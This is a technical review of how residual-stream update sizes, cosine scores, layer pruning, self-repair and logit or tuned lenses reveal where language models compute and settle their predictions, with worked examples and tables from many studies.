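Ordinary tokens have a milder version of the problem, which excluding the first token doesn't correct. The 2024 study also found 10 coordinates in Llama 2 7B that are fairly large at many tokens, none of which are the massive ones. If a constant coordinate of 30 replaced the 1,000 in the example, the relative update size would be 1 instead of 1.41, and the cosine score would be 0.5 instead of 1.

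### How outliers affect reported curves

The effect on a published curve depends on how the researchers average over tokens. In a text of 100 tokens, for example, the first might behave as in the table while the other 99 each have a stream of length 30 and a relative update size of 0.3. Computing the ratio at each token and then averaging gives 0.297 in the middle layers, 0.63 at the layer that writes the outlier and 0.307 at the layer that removes it, so the average is seriously distorted only at the writing layer.

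Csordás and colleagues average ratios in this way, so the first token's outliers can't explain much of the drop halfway through Llama 3.1 70B, particularly if they stay constant through its middle layers as they do in other models. They would also contribute little to the rise in the last few layers, though they could inflate the value at an early layer.

Averaging the vectors first is much riskier. In the same example, the first token accounts for 92% of the total squared length of all the streams. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early test that compared words by averaging the streams of all their tokens. Almost any pair of words, even a random pair, had a cosine of about 1.000 until the researchers excluded the first token.

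In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) measured how much excluding the first token changes a depth score. To compute the score, they averaged each layer's streams over the tokens of a passage, compared the layers across 10,000 passages, and converted the similarities into a single number. Equally varied but unrelated updates would give a score just below 2 however many layers there are, because each stream contains all the earlier updates. They reported how far each model's score fell below this value.

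For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 24% with the first token and 41% without it. For Gemma 3 12B, the original score was about 18% above the reference, but every correction put it 27% to 42% below. One of the corrections kept the first token and scaled all tokens to the same length before averaging.

Here, removing the outlier made the layers look more alike, the opposite of what happened in the worked example. This is probably because the similarity measure first subtracts the average over passages, which cancels a constant outlier but leaves any variation in it. That variation can be large compared with the other coordinates. Researchers therefore can't assume that outliers always make layers look less active. Gahtan and colleagues also found that most models remained below the reference with and without the corrections, so outliers don't explain the whole pattern.

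### The part predictable from the token's own stream

An update can also be long because the layer makes much the same change to many similar streams. Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, separated this shared change from the rest of the update in seven small models. These were four Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, DistilGPT2, and two Mamba models, which use a running state instead of attention to pass information between tokens.

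For a stream h entering a layer, Yoo found 64 similar streams at the same layer and fitted a linear map, T, from those streams to the ones that came out. The map uses only the token's own vector. If h″ is the actual output, then:

- the full update is h″ − h
- the tokenwise part is T(h) − h
- the remainder is h″ − T(h)

The full update and the tokenwise part pointed in almost the same direction, with an absolute cosine near 1. The remainder was often more than 60° away from the tokenwise part. These angles imply that the remainder is short. For example, if the full update is 8° from the tokenwise part and the remainder is 60° from it, the remainder is about 16% as long as the full update.

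In a comparison of different maps, the linear map's average relative error ranged from 0.18 in the group with the lowest errors to 0.62 in the group with the highest.

Yoo then replaced the layer's output with T(h), ran the remaining layers, and measured the KL divergence from the original prediction. The table shows the rank correlation between the relative error and this divergence. A value of 1 would mean that larger errors always changed the prediction more.

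| Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.91 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.84 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.80 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.88 |
| DistilGPT2 | 0.32 |
| Mamba 130M | 0.61 |
| Mamba 370M | 0.87 |

The size of the remainder therefore predicts fairly well how much the output changes without it, except in DistilGPT2. Yoo concludes that the computation that matters most for the output is concentrated in the remainder. The correlations alone don't establish this, because a larger error of almost any kind should change the output more. A stronger test would add random errors of the same length and check whether they change the output less. The correlation also depends on the map. In the high-error group, it was only 0.06 for linear maps but 0.53 for a small neural network.

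If most of an update is predictable, its total length is a poor measure of the rest. Suppose the tokenwise part has length 10 and the remainder is perpendicular to it with length 2. The full update then has length 10.2. Doubling the remainder to 4 raises this to only 10.8, an increase of less than 6%. Ordinary variation in the tokenwise part could easily hide such a change, which may be one reason average update length predicted correct answers so poorly.

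But the tokenwise part can include real computation. The token's stream already contains information that earlier attention sublayers copied from other tokens, and an MLP reads only that stream. Suppose attention has copied "Japan" to the current token and an MLP then finds "Tokyo". This is a serial step, but if similar streams change in similar ways, Yoo's method would assign most of this change to the tokenwise part.

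## Whether a layer with a small update can be removed

The most direct way to test whether a model needs an update is to leave it out. Researchers who want smaller and faster models delete whole layers, a method called layer pruning, and many of them choose the layers that change the residual stream least. Their experiments show how often a model still works well without a layer that makes a small update.

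### The argument for pruning

As Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, if the final stream were the sum of many independent updates, deleting a layer would only remove one small term. But each layer reads what earlier layers wrote, so deleting one also changes the input to every later layer. If the deleted layer barely changed the stream, the next layer still receives nearly the same input and should produce nearly the same update. The same applies to a block of adjacent layers whose output is close to its input.

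The argument also implies that deleting a deep layer should do less damage than deleting a shallow one, because fewer layers come after it to pass the disturbance on. The argument assumes that a small change in a later layer's input causes only a small change in its output.

### How many layers the early studies removed

Men and colleagues deleted the layers with the lowest cosine scores and did no further training. The table gives test scores before and after they deleted 9 of the 32 layers in Llama 2 7B and 10 of the 40 layers in Llama 2 13B.

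| Test | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 45.4 | 44.0 | 55.0 | 54.7 |
| C3 (Chinese reading comprehension) | 43.6 | 39.6 | 47.5 | 46.9 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 71.3 | 53.0 | 74.8 | 66.6 |
| XSum (writing short summaries) | 19.4 | 0.7 | 23.5 | 17.6 |

The smaller model kept its MMLU score but could no longer write summaries. On MMLU, a model only has to rank four answers, which it can do even when its other predictions are poor. In a lower-precision version of Llama 2 7B, deleting nine layers raised perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8 while the MMLU score stayed at about 43. The deleted layers evidently helped a lot in predicting ordinary text, even though the MMLU score didn't depend on them.

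The exact choice of layers also matters. *SimDiff* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the cosine score to prune Llama 2 7B by 25%, and the model still scored 10.1 on XSum.

Men and colleagues also ranked layers by relative update size (the update's length divided by the residual stream's length after the update). They found that this worked only slightly worse than the cosine score, so the evidence about cosine scores is probably a fair guide to relative update size too.

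Gromov and colleagues measured the angle between the input and output of every block of n adjacent layers, using the last token of each text, and deleted the block with the smallest angle. They then trained most of the pruned models briefly on web text to repair the damage, a step they call healing. MMLU accuracy stayed roughly level as they deleted more layers, then suddenly fell to the 25% expected from guessing. The fall came at different points in different models:

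- 45–55% of layers deleted in the Llama 2 models
- 35% in Mistral 7B
- 25% in Phi-2
- 20% in the Qwen models

Llama 2 70B got worse on GSM8K and HellaSwag as soon as Gromov and colleagues deleted any layers. They considered two explanations, that deep layers are needed for reasoning or that small errors build up when a model has to write a long answer. Men and colleagues had suggested the second to explain the failure on summaries. To distinguish between the explanations, Gromov and colleagues had the pruned model write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions. Its accuracy again stayed level at first, which favours the reasoning explanation, at least for a model of this size.

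Good performance after healing doesn't show that the deleted layers were doing little, because the remaining layers can adapt. After healing, deleting the deepest layers (except the last one) worked almost as well as choosing a block by its angle. Hinostroza and colleagues also found that deleting a random 25% of layers was competitive with more careful choices once they had retrained the model. Without healing, deleting the deepest layers quickly damaged Llama 2 70B, so the angle did identify layers that the model could more easily do without when it wasn't retrained.

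### Skipping and swapping single layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted one layer at a time from GPT-2 and Pythia models, and separately swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. They report that the altered models kept 72–95% of their original next-token accuracy. Without the first layer, however, the models spread their probability over many tokens and their predictions became useless. Swapping the last two layers was similarly damaging in Pythia but not in GPT-2.

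In the middle of the network, swapping two neighbouring layers did less harm than deleting one. A swap keeps both layers but prevents the second from reading what the first wrote. If the second depended heavily on the first, the swap should do serious damage. The result suggests that neighbouring middle layers each contribute something but depend little on each other, which fits the skipping experiments by Csordás and colleagues. Lad and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that the order of some operations doesn't matter.

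Layers at both ends of the network make large updates, and removing them does a lot of damage. In all 11 models where Lad and colleagues measured the length of the MLP output, it peaked in the final layers. A layer's large update and its importance can both come from one sublayer. When Men and colleagues deleted the last layer of Llama 2 7B, perplexity rose from 7.60 to 13.37. Deleting only its MLP raised perplexity to 12.35, and deleting only its attention raised it to 7.65. Their explanation is that the last MLP works as part of the output matrix.

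In an earlier deletion test, Belrose and colleagues found that only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer raised perplexity almost imperceptibly.

Different tests can also pick different layers as redundant. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, compared two tests for choosing which layer of Qwen3 8B to delete. The first measures how similarly layers represent a set of inputs, and the second measures how much the output changes when layers trade places. Deleting the layer chosen by similarity raised perplexity by 9.6%, while deleting the layer chosen by the swap test raised it by 2.5%. With three layers deleted, the increases were 24.3% and 10.2%.

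Garcia also tested copying one layer's weights over another's. For Qwen3 8B, this was a much worse guide to pruning than the swap test, but for Llama 3.1 8B the two were equally good.

### A crucial layer with a tiny cosine score

The theorem by Hinostroza and colleagues shows how the pruning argument can fail completely. A simplified version of their proof uses a stream with three coordinates. The model outputs A if the first coordinate is larger than the second, and B otherwise. The correct output is always A.

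| Step | Stream afterwards | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 1, 0) | – |
| Layer 1 adds 100 to the third coordinate | (0, 1, 100) | 0.99 |
| Layer 2 adds 1 to the first coordinate | (1, 1, 100) | 0.00005 |
| Layer 3 adds 100 times the first coordinate to itself and removes the 100 from the third | (101, 1, 0) | 0.99 |

The full model outputs A. Without layer 2, layer 3 has nothing to amplify, so the stream ends at (0, 1, 0) and the model outputs B. Layer 1 has a score of 0.99, but without it the first coordinate still ends at 101 and the model still outputs A. Replacing 100 with a large enough number makes layer 2's score arbitrarily small.

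Normalisation doesn't prevent this. In this construction, every token's stream has the same length at any given layer, so the learned gains can undo the division.

In the general proof, each possible answer has its own coordinate. Layer 3 also writes a weak signal for a wrong answer, which normally has no effect because the correct signal is much stronger. If layer 2 is removed, the wrong signal becomes the strongest, and accuracy falls from 100% to zero.

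The third coordinate is artificial, but massive activations can lower cosine scores in trained models in the same way.

### How well the score predicts lost accuracy

To see how far trained models resemble this example, Hinostroza and colleagues deleted layers one at a time from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo and measured accuracy on ten datasets. They left out the two layers at each end, which they considered obviously important. For the other 28 layers in each model, the correlations between cosine score and change in accuracy were:

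| Model | Correlation | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | −0.46 | 21% |
| Mistral | −0.23 | 5% |
| OLMo | −0.15 | 2% |

The correlations are negative, apparently because a loss of accuracy counts as a negative change. Layers with higher scores therefore tend to matter more, but the correlation is weak to moderate on average and varies between models. Including the layers at either end of the model would probably have strengthened it, since those layers usually make large updates and cause a large loss of accuracy when removed.

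Hinostroza and colleagues also report that the cosine score ranked layers wrongly in 93.8% of cases. This standard is strict, because it counts a layer as wrongly ranked if it is even one place off. A random ranking of 28 layers would misplace 96.4% of them on average. By their looser standard, which ignores small errors, the score was still wrong in 53.6% of cases.

The cosine score fails most clearly at layer 16 of OLMo. The layer scores very low, but deleting it reduced accuracy by an average of 66% across the ten datasets, and to the level of guessing on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Hinostroza and colleagues think later layers amplify its small update, as in the proof. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the low score and the lost accuracy. The score is also an average over tokens, so a layer could make a large change at one important token and still score low.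 If a layer scores 0.5 at one token in a hundred and 0.01 at the rest, its average is about 0.015.

The effect of deleting a layer also depends on the task. Deleting layer 14 of OLMo reduced its accuracy by about 41% on MathInstruct, a dataset of maths problems, but by about 1% on CodeAlpaca, a dataset of programming tasks. Deleting layer 23 of Mistral improved its accuracy on MathInstruct by about 25% and reduced it on CodeAlpaca by about 6%. Cosine scores were almost the same for every dataset, so nobody could have predicted these differences from them.

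For these two datasets, however, accuracy is how often the model correctly predicts the last token of an example. A change in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the model became better or worse at maths or programming.

### Reasoning after pruning

Hinostroza and colleagues also re-examined the claim that reasoning suffers as soon as any layers are deleted. They used Llama 3 8B instead of Llama 2 70B and deleted the layers whose removal reduced accuracy the least on each task's training examples. The model kept more than 75% accuracy on HellaSwag after losing 22% of its layers. On GSM8K, it lost little accuracy after two deletions.

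The HellaSwag result shows that choosing layers by cosine score removed some that this task needs and kept others that it doesn't. But Hinostroza and colleagues also changed the procedure. They deleted layers one at a time and measured again after each deletion, whereas Gromov and colleagues deleted a block of adjacent layers at once. When Hinostroza and colleagues used their procedure with the cosine score, HellaSwag accuracy also fell less abruptly, so the new measure accounts for only part of the improvement. The evidence that GSM8K needs many layers is still strong, since the new measure helped only with the first few deletions.

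The next table compares several ways of choosing what to delete from Llama 3 8B. Each method removed 25% of the model without healing. The figures are average accuracies over eight multiple-choice tests.

| What they used to choose layers | Separate choice for each test | One choice for all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Lost accuracy on the tests' training examples | 67.5 | 65.0 |
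| Cosine score | 59.5 | 60.1 |
| Change in output probabilities | 57.4 | 55.4 |
| Rise in perplexity | 54.9 | 47.1 |
| Lost accuracy on C4 (web text) | – | 50.2 |

Lost accuracy works best when researchers measure it on the kind of task they care about. But three of the methods that measure the effect of a deletion directly, including lost accuracy measured on web text, did worse than the cosine score. A layer's importance for one kind of text can be a poor guide to its importance for another. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), a paper on vision models, cites a similar result for Llama and Qwen, where the layers that look redundant change substantially with the objective used to identify them.

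The cosine score is also much faster to use. Hinostroza and colleagues took about 9 minutes on average to prune Llama 3 8B with it, compared with 4.6 hours using lost accuracy.

### When later layers compensate

The accuracy lost by removing a layer doesn't show how much the layer normally computes, because the rest of the network can respond to its absence. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and so could teach it to cope with missing parts. The study also found that late MLPs tend to lower the score of the most likely token. This might explain some of the compensation, because if an attention layer raises that score less than usual, the late MLPs may also lower it less.

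Normalisation can partly compensate for a removed update, even if later layers don't respond to the removal. Suppose the final stream is (8, 6), which has length 10, and the prediction depends on the second coordinate divided by the stream's length, or 0.6. An attention head supplied 3 of the 6. Removing the head's output changes the stream to (8, 3), which has length 8.54, so the value falls to 0.35. It would have fallen to 0.3 if the length had stayed at 10, so normalisation made up for about a sixth of the loss.

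*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this effect in trained models, using the tokens on which each head had the strongest direct effect. On average, normalisation made up for around 30% of the effect of a removed head. These results are for attention heads and attention layers, so the share could differ for whole layers.

Deleting a layer can also change how much the others matter. Hinostroza and colleagues deleted eight layers from Mistral one at a time, choosing each by how much its deletion reduced accuracy on MathInstruct. Layer 17 went from moderately to highly important after several later layers were deleted. Layer 31 became less important after layer 23 was deleted, perhaps because it had been correcting layer 23's harmful effects. Deleting some layers would have improved accuracy at first, but no longer did after other layers were deleted.

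These interactions make the effects of single deletions a poor guide to which layers can be removed together. When Hinostroza and colleagues chose all eight layers from the initial measurements, accuracy fell to 0.22. When they measured again after every deletion, they removed a different set of eight and accuracy was 0.44. With the cosine score, the two procedures gave nearly identical results, because deleting one layer barely changed the scores of the others.

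### When later layers receive unfamiliar inputs

Deleting a layer can also make it seem to compute more than it does. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Prune&Comp* that every layer they measured in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B increased the average size of the stream's coordinates, one early layer by more than 70%. Deleting a layer therefore leaves the stream vector shorter than it was in training, so the next update changes its direction more.

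*Prune&Comp* compensates for a removed layer by multiplying the stream by a constant where the layer used to be. It applies the constant by scaling the weights in earlier layers that write to the stream, so the pruned model needs no extra computation. The method also removes layers one at a time and recalculates the importance of the remaining layers after each removal.

The table shows perplexity on Llama 3 8B, averaged over three collections of text. The original model's perplexity was 8.5.

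| Layers deleted | What they used to choose layers | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Cosine score | 28.7 | 14.6 |
| 5 | Rise in perplexity | 15.5 | 13.0 |
| 7 | Cosine score | 58.4 | 27.2 |
| 7 | Rise in perplexity | 18.2 | 16.2 |

With five layers deleted, the method nearly eliminated the difference between the cosine score and measured perplexity, but with seven deleted, the cosine score remained clearly worse. Some of the harm that researchers attribute to a bad choice of layers may therefore come from the shortened stream. Multiplying by a constant requires no computation about the text, so this part of the harm doesn't show that the deleted layers were computing anything useful. The table doesn't show how large this part is, because the method also changed how layers were chosen.

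### Adding magnitude to the cosine score

Because the cosine score ignores changes in length, *SimDiff* combines it with the size of the update. A layer's importance is

α × sigmoid(D) + (1 − α) × S/2,

where S is the cosine score and D is the size of the update. The sigmoid function maps D to a number between 0 and 1, and α sets the weight of the two terms. There are two versions of D. One averages the squared length of the update over tokens, which gives large updates extra weight. The other averages the absolute change in each coordinate.

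When 25% of Llama 2 7B's layers were deleted, choosing them with the squared version retained 91.4% of the original model's average score across ten tests, compared with 88.5% for the cosine score alone. The whole advantage comes from one test, which asks what a pronoun refers to. The model pruned with the squared version scored 60.6 on it, above the original model's 37.5, while the model pruned with the cosine score alone scored 36.5. On the other nine tests, pruning with the cosine score alone gave the higher average (44.0 against 43.0).

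The results on Llama 3.1 8B are more convincing. The table shows the share of the original average score that each pruned model retained.

| Layers deleted (of 32) | Cosine score | SimDiff, squared | SimDiff, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90.0% | 90.2% | 89.5% |
| 6 | 84.0% | 84.5% | 84.0% |
| 8 | 58.6% | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| 10 | 62.5% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| 12 | 61.6% | 61.8% | 65.7% |

Considering magnitude when choosing layers makes almost no difference for the first six deletions but a large one at eight, where choosing by cosine score suddenly fails. The model did slightly better with ten layers deleted than with eight, which also suggests that the combination of missing layers matters as well as their number.

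These gains come from the way α was chosen as well as from magnitude. The researchers pruned the model with different values of α, measured its perplexity on 100 text samples, and kept the value that worked best. SimDiff therefore uses direct information about the effects of deletion, which the cosine score does not use.

D also measures absolute rather than relative size. Since updates tend to get larger with depth, including D favours keeping late layers, which the cosine score tends to delete. SimDiff may therefore do better partly because it removes fewer layers from the same part of the network. Comparing it with a rule that only spreads deletions over more of the network would show how much the size of the updates adds to its performance.

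## Whether small updates mean the prediction has settled

Without deleting layers, researchers can read a prediction from the residual stream after each layer and find the layer from which that prediction stops changing (the settling layer). The size of an update and its effect on the prediction can differ, and either can be large while the other is small. Small updates after the settling layer therefore don't confirm that the remaining layers are idle, though the settled prediction may make them look that way.

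### How long an update must be to change the prediction

For two tokens A and B, let d be the difference between their rows in the output matrix, A's minus B's, with each coordinate multiplied by the corresponding gain of the final normalisation. If h is the residual stream vector, then under the logit lens A leads when d · h is positive and B leads when it is negative. The shortest update that brings them level has length |d · h| / |d|. As a fraction of the stream's length, this is the absolute cosine between h and d, so two nearly tied tokens can change places after a tiny update.

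Suppose the stream is (10, −0.1, 0), the output vectors are (0, 5, 0) for A and (0, −5, 0) for B, and all gains are one.

| Update | Relative size | Cosine score | Probabilities of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 46/54 |
| (0, 0.2, 0) | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 54/46 |
| (0, 0, 10) | 1 | 0.29 | 47/53 |

The short update points along d and moves A ahead of B. The other update is fifty times as long, but B stays ahead because the update is perpendicular to d.

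Small updates guarantee that the prediction has settled if all the remaining updates together are too short to make another token the top prediction. This is a much stronger condition than each update being small. Twenty updates that are each 1% as long as the stream could together move it by 20% of its length, which can be enough to change the top prediction even when no single update would.

### What the tuned lens corrects

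In the example above, an early layer could write strong evidence for A in the third coordinate, which both output vectors ignore, and a late layer could copy it into the second. The logit lens would show no sign of A until the late layer copied the evidence, even though it had been in the residual stream since the early layer.

The tuned lens could show A sooner, because its trained matrix can move the evidence from the third coordinate to the second. Its offset can make up for the average of the remaining updates. Training minimises the KL divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's final one. Because the target is the model's own output rather than the correct answer, training does little to make the lens solve the task itself.

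Belrose and colleagues also showed how much the coordinates change with depth. In Pythia 12B, they compared the layers' covariance matrices, which describe how the stream's coordinates vary together. After they removed two outlier coordinates that appear at layer 4 and dominated the comparison, the matrices became steadily less alike as the distance between layers grew. To check that the tuned lens reads information the model uses, they found the directions that most affected the lens at layer 18 of Pythia 410M and removed each from the model's stream. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89.

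The choice of lens can reverse a conclusion about difficulty. For each multiple-choice question, Belrose and colleagues found the settling layer in Pythia 12B, the layer after which the top prediction stops changing. They also found the point in training after which the model's answer stopped changing, assuming that harder questions take longer to learn. The table gives the rank correlations between the two for some of the tasks.

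| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| QQP (whether two questions mean the same) | 0.59 | −0.34 |
| QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) | 0.41 | −0.10 |
| RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) | 0.16 | 0.35 |

With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive on all 11 listed tasks, and on eight of them it was higher than with the logit lens. This is better evidence about difficulty than a comparison between datasets, because each correlation compares questions of the same kind. But a near tie between two answers could also produce a positive correlation. If the final margin is small, a slight change can flip the answer late in training and late in the network, even if the question needs no extra steps.

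In the models that Lombardo and colleagues studied, large updates in a small number of directions put the leading token into the form that the output matrix uses. This happens over roughly the last fifth of the layers. The trained lens's accuracy at identifying that token changes gradually through the whole network, with no sudden change at that stage. Some of the largest updates therefore seem to convert a prediction into that form as well as improve it.

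### When predictions settle

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues used the tuned lens on four models with up to 8 billion parameters and describe a pattern they call "guess-then-refine" (*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, 2026). At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of top predictions, compared with about a third at the last layer. Later layers replaced about 80% of these early guesses, and nearly all the early guesses of rare tokens.

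A trained lens might favour common words even if the stream contained nothing about the text, because common words would then be the best guess. To test this, Gupta and colleagues trained a new lens in which errors on "the" counted a thousandth as much. "The" was still the second most frequent early prediction. This is evidence against a simple bias in the lens, though they changed the weight of only one word, and the output vector for "the" may resemble those of other common words. The plain logit lens gave mostly rare tokens at early layers, which they attribute to its failure to decode those layers.

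Some tokens became the top prediction at much earlier layers than others. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first became the top prediction at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. When Pythia 6.9B correctly answered a factual question with three tokens, the first token became the top prediction at around layer 27, the second at around 20 and the third at around 12. This makes sense for an answer like "New York City", where each token makes the next easier to predict.

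The early arrival of "the" is weaker evidence that the model had finished computing its prediction. If the lens outputs "the" almost everywhere, it will match the final prediction from the first layer whenever that prediction is "the". Gupta and colleagues found similar patterns when they used the last layer at which each token reached a given rank. This measure excludes early guesses that were dropped and later restored, but it still counts a default guess as early settling if that guess happens to remain through the final layer.

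Their experiment on multiple-choice questions doesn't depend on a lens. While Pythia 6.9B answered an MMLU question, they replaced its stream at one layer with the stream from a question about whether a text was positive or negative. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when they did this in the early layers, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in the later layers. The model therefore seems to settle the type of answer around the middle of the network and choose among the options later.

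Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, measured settling in six models with 7 to 21 billion parameters. Hu defines the settling layer as the first layer where the logit lens's top token matches the final top token and stays the same through all later layers. The share of tokens that settled in the last quarter of the layers ranged from 33% in Llama 3.1 8B to 85% in gpt-oss 20B, and it was above half in five of the six models. The lens's distribution narrowed earlier, around the middle of the network, so the models seem to reduce the number of candidates well before the top token stops changing.

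In Llama 3.1 8B, as in the 70B version, relative updates shrink sharply halfway through the network. But for a third of the 8B model's tokens, the top prediction settled only in the last quarter. Some of those predictions may have changed in the final few layers, where updates grow again.

The difference between 33% and 85% doesn't show that gpt-oss does more computation on each token. Hu used the plain logit lens, and gpt-oss may hold its predictions in other coordinates through more of its layers. Each model also generated its own text, so the models weren't compared on the same tokens. In one run of 2,048 tokens, the Llama model fell into a loop and used only 45 distinct tokens, and a repeated phrase is very easy to continue. Hu used nine prompts, always took the most likely token, and left out the chat format that several of the models are meant to be used with.

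Later layers can still contribute to the prediction after the top token has settled. In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) tracked the five highest-ranked tokens in GPT-2 XL. The top token tended to settle first, then the second, and so on. The second-ranked token matters when a model samples from its probabilities instead of always taking the top token. When the top token was wrong, the second was right 32% of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the end, but only 17% of the time if the last layer determined it. The extra layers may not have caused the higher accuracy, though, because the second-ranked token could also settle sooner where the text is easier to predict.

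Lioubashevski and colleagues propose that the model treats each rank as a separate task and moves on to the next when one is done. But they found that the ranks settled in much the same order, at least for the first four, in a GPT-2 XL with random weights. That network has learned nothing about language, so it can't be using more computation for some words than others. An orderly pattern of settling is therefore not by itself a sign of useful computation.

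The spacing of the scores may explain why first place settles before second and third. Among a large number of random scores, the gaps between neighboring scores shrink going down from the top, roughly in the proportions 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. The same disturbance is therefore less likely to change first place than second or third. If so, settling time depends partly on the gaps between scores.

### Deep-thinking tokens

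Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, use late settling as a measure of how much effort a model puts into an answer. For each token the model writes, they compare the logit-lens distribution at layer ℓ with the final distribution, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q),

where p is the final distribution, q is the one at layer ℓ, and H is entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability. In bits, D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they give probability to entirely different tokens.

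A token settles at the first layer where D is at most a threshold g, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.5. It counts as a deep-thinking token if it settles at or beyond a fraction ρ = 0.85 of the network's depth, which means layers 31 to 36 in a 36-layer model. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in an answer.

A threshold of 0.5 is loose. If the final distribution puts all its probability on one token, D reaches 0.5 once the lens gives that token about 29%. The prediction also doesn't have to stay settled, because Chen and colleagues use the lowest D so far. A prediction that comes close to the final distribution at layer 10 and then moves away until layer 34 still counts as settled at layer 10.

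They tested the deep-thinking ratio on three sets of competition maths problems and on GPQA-Diamond, using four reasoning models, two of them at three reasoning levels each. They sampled 25 answers per question, sorted them into five groups by ratio, and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the groups. The correlation averaged 0.69 and was negative in only 2 of 32 combinations of model, reasoning level and dataset.

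| Measure | Average correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deep-thinking ratio | 0.69 |
| Distance of the output probabilities from uniform | 0.61 |
| Fewer tokens | 0.59 |
| Average log probability of the tokens written | 0.53 |

The ratio is less useful for judging a single answer than these figures suggest. If accuracy rose evenly from 50% to 54% over five evenly spaced groups, the correlation would be 1, even though knowing an answer's group would barely help predict whether it was right. Each group also mixes answers to different questions, so the correlation could arise because the ratio is higher on questions that are easy for the model.

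Chen and colleagues' selection experiment does compare answers to the same question. They sampled 48 answers, kept the half with the highest ratio over the first 50 tokens, and took a majority vote. With gpt-oss 120B on the AIME 2025 problems, this scored 94.7%, compared with 92.7% for a vote over all 48, and used about half as many tokens. The advantage is small, though elsewhere the paper gives the full vote's score as 90.0%. A random half would save about as many tokens and might score nearly as well, but Chen and colleagues don't report that comparison.

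The link between the ratio and accuracy depends more on g than on ρ. The paper tested this with gpt-oss 20B on GPQA-Diamond, changing one threshold at a time. Accuracy rose less clearly with the ratio when g was 0.25 than when it was 0.5 or 0.75. Moving ρ between 0.8 and 0.95 changed the ratios but kept the relationship positive. The trend was slightly less stable with g at 0.75 and with ρ at 0.9 or 0.95. By definition, raising either threshold can only lower the ratio, although the paper describes ρ as having the opposite effect.

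It is less clear that the ratio measures effort. Chen and colleagues give two answers by gpt-oss 120B to the same geometry problem. The correct one had 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%, and the wrong one had 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%. The wrong answer therefore contained about 3,850 deep-thinking tokens, more than five times as many as the correct one. If each of these tokens represents effort, the wrong answer took far more effort despite its lower ratio.

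The ratio also fell when they raised gpt-oss 120B's reasoning level, while accuracy increased. They suggest that the model spreads its work over more tokens at higher levels, so each token needs fewer late revisions. They conclude that the ratio may not be comparable between models or settings.

### HyperLens

*HyperLens* (Lu, Fan and Xu, 2026) corrects the logit lens without training anything. It passes the stream from an intermediate layer through the model's last m layers before applying the output matrix. With m = 5 in the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B, a stream from layer 10 skips layers 11 to 23 and goes through layers 24 to 28. If the last layers convert predictions into the form that the output matrix decodes, they can do the same for an earlier stream, much as the tuned lens does with a trained matrix.

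At each depth, Lu and colleagues average the probability of the K most likely tokens over the whole answer to get the confidence, C. They then add up 1 − C over the layers from the point where confidence begins its final rise, and call the total the refinement area, Ω, their measure of "cognitive effort". One layer with zero confidence adds 1 to Ω, and two layers with 50% confidence together add the same amount.

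For Qwen2.5-7B, Ω was 1.78 on CoNaLa, a dataset of short Python tasks, and 3.05 on APPS, a dataset of harder programming problems. The two confidence curves were indistinguishable with m = 0, which is the plain logit lens, but with m = 5, confidence rose clearly earlier on CoNaLa.

The plain lens (m = 0) did better when Lu and colleagues compared easy and hard datasets in mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge. Across eight models, Ω was larger for the hard dataset in almost every case. Using extra layers raised the largest difference in Ω between easy and hard datasets from 1.1 to 2.0. But for each model they picked the m among 1, 3 and 5 that gave the largest difference, which favours the new method. Choosing m on some datasets and testing it on others would give a fairer estimate.

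C can also be high before the prediction has settled. It measures how much probability the leading tokens have, but not whether they match the final ones. If "Osaka" has 95% probability at one layer and "Tokyo" has 95% at the last, both layers count as equally confident. The late layers also receive a stream that has skipped much of the network, so C partly reflects how well they handle unfamiliar input.

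The datasets differ in much more than difficulty. The mathematics comparison is between the two easiest levels of the MATH dataset and the AIME competition, and the logic comparison is between RuleTaker and ZebraLogic, which use different kinds of puzzles. The topics, wording and length of the answers can all change the mix of tokens a model writes, and Ω is an average over all those tokens. An answer with many predictable connecting words will have a lower Ω than one that is mostly formulas, even if both solve the same problem.

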